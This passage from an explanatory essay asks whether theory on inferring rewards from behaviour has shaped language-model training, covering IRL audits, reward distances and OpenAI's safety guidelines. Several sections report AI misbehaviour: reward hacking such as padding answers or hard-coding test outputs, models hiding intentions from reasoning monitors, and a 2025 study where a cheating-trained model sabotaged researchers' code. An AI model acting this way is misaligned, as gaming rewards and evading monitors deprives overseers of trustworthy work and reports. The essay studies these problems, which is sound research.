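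AISI also asks when a learned reward stays accurate if the system sees only part of the world and starts from wrong assumptions, and says it knows of no earlier work on this question. Lang and colleagues' analysis of evaluators with limited information covers a related case, and a second part of the agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, does cite it. That part calls for theoretical models of what goes wrong when developers train a reward model on human judgements, and separates errors in the judgements from errors in how the reward model generalises. It doesn't mention IRL or identifiability.

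So at least one public programme, AISI's, regards identifying human values as an open problem worth solving. But its suggested reading on wrong objectives covers Goodhart's law and reward hacking, and omits the main papers on identifiability. AISI cites Skalse only for the 2022 work on reward hacking. A researcher who came to the subject through this agenda might not learn how much of the question has already been answered.

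The research is linked more closely to Guaranteed Safe AI, the approach Skalse moved to, through the people involved. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 17 authors for the 2024 proposal, including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Skalse, Russell and Abate. The approach aims to build AI systems with a quantitative guarantee that their outputs meet a formal safety specification, given a model of the world.

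Such a guarantee depends on the specification being right. Engineers can write some requirements by hand, such as a reactor's maximum temperature, without inferring anything from behaviour. But if developers learned a requirement like "do what the patient would want" from the patient's choices, they would face the same ambiguity as any other user of IRL, and a proof that the system meets the specification would not reveal that the specification was wrong.

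## Have developers of language models used the results?

Companies that train language models rely on learned rewards, so they have good reason to ask whether those rewards are right. A developer could use the theory by citing its theorems, adopting its vocabulary, using tools based on it, or changing a decision about training or testing because of it. Papers on language models from 2024 to 2026 sometimes cite the theorems, often use the vocabulary and rarely use the tools. A changed decision would be the strongest sign of influence, but no example appeared in these papers or in a newspaper's account of OpenAI's new training guidelines.

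That is a small sample. It leaves out system cards (the test reports that developers publish when they release a model), developers' own papers on building reward models, and the International AI Safety Report 2026. Companies may also use the results without saying so.

### Recovering a language model's objective

The most direct application uses IRL on the language model itself. An auditor outside the company can ask a model questions but usually can't see the reward that shaped its answers, so some researchers try to infer that reward from the answers. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends IRL for probing learned rewards and suggests testing how robust those rewards are to different assumptions about human thinking.

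This version of the problem is easier in one respect. An observer of people has to guess how wants turn into actions, whereas developers choose a language model's training objective themselves. If training found the best policy under the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, the formula behind direct preference optimization (DPO) gives

r(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt x

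where π is the trained model and π_ref is the model before training. An auditor who can sample from both can work out the reward from the change in behaviour, apart from the constants and the penalty weight λ.

Suppose the original model answers a question briefly 80% of the time and at length 20% of the time, while the trained model does each half the time. The long answer's reward must then exceed the short one's by λ log 4, or 1.39λ. The auditor learns that training favoured long answers, but not by how much, because λ is unknown. If every long answer in the sample cites its sources and no short one does, the auditor also cannot tell whether the reward was for length or for citing sources.

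In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then tried to recover that reward by looking for one that scored non-toxic answers from the trained model well above toxic ones from the original. The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy.

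They also used the recovered rewards to train models. For the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. For the larger one it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2%.

The ambiguity appeared in the results. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and eight of those for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues call this variety a strength because it may reflect the variety of human preferences. The experiment doesn't support that interpretation, since a single classifier supplied the true reward and no human preferences varied. The eight rewards are snapshots of one fitting process, and a user can't tell from the model's behaviour which one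 to prefer.

In a later paper, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), five of the same researchers treated the ambiguity as a danger. Bou, Patel and colleagues kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features of the text, and applied the Bradley–Terry formula as if the trained model's answer had won a comparison with the original model's. They split the data into five rounds, each narrowing the distribution from the previous round.

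A model trained on the average reward after the first round learned to exploit that reward, avoiding toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did, without these failures. The experiment connects uncertainty about a reward with a concrete failure in training, which few of the theoretical papers do.

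The theorems describe a failure that persists even with unlimited data, but Bou and colleagues also use "non-identifiability" for the uncertainty that remained after the first fifth of their data, which more data of the same kind then reduced.

Their measure of progress, how much the distribution over rewards shrinks, has a related weakness because their approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent. Suppose an answer's length and its number of sources always rise together, and the weight on each starts with a standard deviation of 1. Enough data can fix the sum of the two weights to within 0.1, but each weight still has a standard deviation of 0.71. The approximation gives 0.1 for each weight, so the ambiguity appears to vanish even though no amount of similar data could remove it.

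Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, went further and tried to repair the trained model. Most of them work at universities, but two are at Salesforce and Meta AI. They train a network to pick out the trained model's answer to a prompt from a set where the other answers come from the original model. With unlimited data and perfect training, the network's score for an answer equals log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

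The researchers then use a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's internal activity as a small number of active features, to split each score into contributions from those features. They flag features that contribute unusually large amounts to the scores of known examples of cheating. Using these features, they identified cheating answers with more than 90% precision. Further training that ignored or penalised the flagged features reduced cheating and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level.

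Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, but say that they need only one that faithfully explains the change in behaviour. That is reasonable for detecting known kinds of cheating. It also affects how to read their tests. In one test, models trained on the reconstructed reward were almost indistinguishable from the model under study, winning within two percentage points of half their comparisons. This is what the algebra predicts with a penalty weight of 1, because

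π_ref(y | x) × exp( log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ) = π(y | x)

Any reward that differs from this one only by a constant for each prompt would pass the same test. The reported correlation of at least 0.89 with the reward used in training is better evidence that the method recovers something real.

The constants could still distort the search for suspicious features. If most of the known cheating occurred on medical questions, and the network gave all medical answers high scores, a feature that merely marks the medical topic would look like a sign of cheating. Comparing honest and cheating answers to the same question would avoid this.

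Recovering the training reward would also not show what a model will pursue in situations unlike the sampled prompts. Two models can answer every sampled question identically but behave differently on a long task with access to tools.

### Influence and rediscovery

The concern about ambiguity in these papers comes from different sources. Joselowitz and colleagues cite Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues on what comparisons determine about a reward function. Bou and colleagues cite none of Skalse's papers and attribute the problem to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. Beigi and colleagues cite the 2018 work by Fu and others on adversarial IRL. Bou, Beigi and their colleagues could therefore have known about the ambiguity without the recent theorems.

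All three also cite *Open problems and fundamental limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a 2023 review by Casper and others. By then, it was a standard reference for criticism of reward models, and it dealt with language models directly. A researcher could learn from it, without reading any IRL theory, that learned rewards are unreliable.

DPO is probably the most influential method that exploits an ambiguous reward, but it isn't evidence that the theorems had influence, because the ambiguity it exploits follows directly from the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952.

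A developer's use of the term "reward hacking" is also poor evidence that the formal theory influenced them. Papers by Joselowitz and colleagues and by Beigi and colleagues both cite the 2022 paper in which Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally defined the term. But Beigi and colleagues use it for a model that exploits misleading cues to raise its score, for example by padding its answers, and researchers had discussed that problem under the same name for years.

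### Reward distances outside grid worlds

The EPIC distance has been applied to a large pretrained model, though in work on images. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a description, to reward an agent for reaching a goal described in words. To check the scores, the paper calculates their EPIC distance from a true reward that is high at the goal and low elsewhere. Both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, so EPIC's correction for potential shaping just subtracts a constant from each. The distance therefore depends only on the correlation between CLIP's scores and the true reward. Suppose half the test pictures show the goal and score 0.30 on average, while the others average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. The correlation is then 0.71 and the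 distance 0.38. Halving the standard deviation would reduce the distance to 0.23.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists EPIC, DARD and STARC among the ways to evaluate reward models, and considers such distances particularly suitable when data with true rewards exist. The two studies of toxicity had such data but mainly used other measures, such as classification accuracy and calibration. Beigi and colleagues came closer to measuring a distance by reporting a correlation of 0.89. If this were the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average score, the EPIC formula would convert it to a distance of 0.23.

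Benchmarks are the more familiar way to test a language reward model. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* mentions some from 2024 that cover communication, safety and reasoning. Such a benchmark typically counts how often the reward model scores the better of two answers higher, a count that can hide a large error.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
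| B | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, but its STARC distance from the true reward is 0.47. Suppose a model always gives answer B, and further training makes it give A 10% of the time and C the rest of the time. The average learned reward rises from 0.1 to 0.3, while the average true reward falls from 2.9 to 0.3. Training to completion would do no harm, because the model would always give answer A, but developers rarely train a language model that far.

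### OpenAI's training guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says its guidelines are early.

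The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, use both AI agents and people to check the training data, and adjust automated graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test. The graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to hide its intentions from monitors that read that reasoning. The list also includes stronger sandboxes (isolated computing environments), tamper-proof records and live monitoring. None of these measures requires a developer to infer a reward from behaviour or measure the distance between two rewards.

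OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company divides its effort between making models behave well and containing them. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

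This approach may partly explain why the theory has had little effect. A company that already assumes its rewards are flawed can focus on containment without working out how flawed they are. But a safety case also needs an argument that the trained model will behave well once it has wider access. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* calls for guarantees based on explicit assumptions that others can check, which is close to what a safety case should contain.

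The theorems could supply some of those assumptions. A safety case could state, for example, whether the people who judged the model saw everything it did, and whether its actions will have the same chances of success in deployment as in training. A developer could examine both without calculating the distance between rewards.

### Why the theory may have had little effect

Most of the theorems assume finitely many states, and many experiments use small grids. Text of a fixed length satisfies this assumption, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^100 different answers of 20 tokens, too many for anyone to list their rewards or calculate the constants in a regret bound. The theorems about which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged are more useful because they don't depend on the number of states. They imply that comparing answers to the same prompt, however many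 comparisons a developer collects, will never make scores comparable across prompts.

Engineers may also discount a theorem that shows only that some possible reward would cause trouble. The objection is fair when nobody optimises the reward, but training tends to exploit the reward's errors. The broken-off answers in Bou and colleagues' experiment, for instance, arose without anyone designing them. Still, the theorems don't show how likely such a failure is, so an engineer can't use them to decide whether another month of work on a reward model is worthwhile.

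A stronger explanation is that developers have no ready procedure to follow. Computing the STARC distance of Skalse and colleagues requires the transition probabilities as well as the true reward. These probabilities are simple for a single written answer, because each token is added to the text with certainty, but nobody knows them for an agent that searches the web or runs programs. EPIC doesn't require them, but it isn't a safe substitute. Skalse and Abate prove that it can assign nearly the maximum distance to two rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution and so lead to the same behaviour.

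A developer who doesn't know the true reward could still use distances by training several reward models on the same comparisons and measuring how far apart they are. If two of them are 0.6 apart, at least one must be 0.3 or more from the true reward. A small distance would not show that the models are close to the true reward, because they could all be wrong in the same way. This check would take fairly little compute for single answers, but the sampled answers might not include the rare ones that training later favours.

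Developers can also limit the damage by penalising large changes in a model's behaviour and collecting new judgements as it improves. This keeps the model close to the data on which they trained its reward. For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, it probably removes much of the danger that the transfer theorems describe. An earlier evaluation can also still be useful after the environment changes. In an early test, Gleave and colleagues found that a reward's distance from the true one predicted how well agents trained on it performed, even in a maze that differed from the one used for learning.

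The case that these results matter is stronger for agents that work for hours in unfamiliar computer systems. Suppose people judge an agent's plans before they know the outcomes, and one plan is to run a script that fails 1% of the time. One reward gives 1 point for success and −1 for failure, while another gives 2 points for success and −100 for failure. The plan is worth 0.98 points under both, so we can't use people's judgements of it to tell the two rewards apart. In a system where the script fails 10% of the time, the plan is worth 0.8 points under the first reward and −8.2 under the second. A safer plan worth 0.5 points under both rewards would then be better only under the second.

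Asking people to compare outcomes as well as plans would help tell the two rewards apart. The example shows how a reward could fail in a new environment, but it doesn't show that one has. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack would confirm the theorems only if someone traced it to an ambiguous reward or a wrong model of the people who judged the agents.

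Automatically checked rewards are perhaps the best reason for developers to ignore much of the theory. When a program earns a point for passing its tests, nobody needs a model of how people's wants lead to their behaviour, so the theorems about IRL and Boltzmann noise have no direct bearing on training. However, AISI notes that developers still use reward models for open-ended questions that no program can check.

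The theory of wrong rewards also applies to automatic tests. Suppose a model can write a program that sorts any list, one that only returns stored answers for the ten lists in the test, or one that does nothing. Their true values are 1, 0 and 0, but they score 1, 1 and 0 on the test. The STARC distance between these two rewards is 0.5, and a model that chooses the second program gets full marks but no true reward.

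Real training environments can have similar loopholes. Hubinger (2025) and others at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. The model learned to cheat. It then also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage, including of the code for the researchers' own paper. These results show that an exploitable reward can cause harm even when no model of human behaviour is involved, but they don't test the theorems about distance or hackability.

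Developers usually close each loophole in a training environment when they find it. AISI suspects that this leaves the loopholes that are hardest to notice, and asks researchers for a theoretical model of the process. A language model trained in the repaired environments might learn increasingly complicated ways to cheat. AISI suggests that a statistical analysis of Goodhart's law could help predict the outcome. Such work would build more naturally on the theory about optimising a wrong reward than on the theorems about inferring a reward from behaviour.
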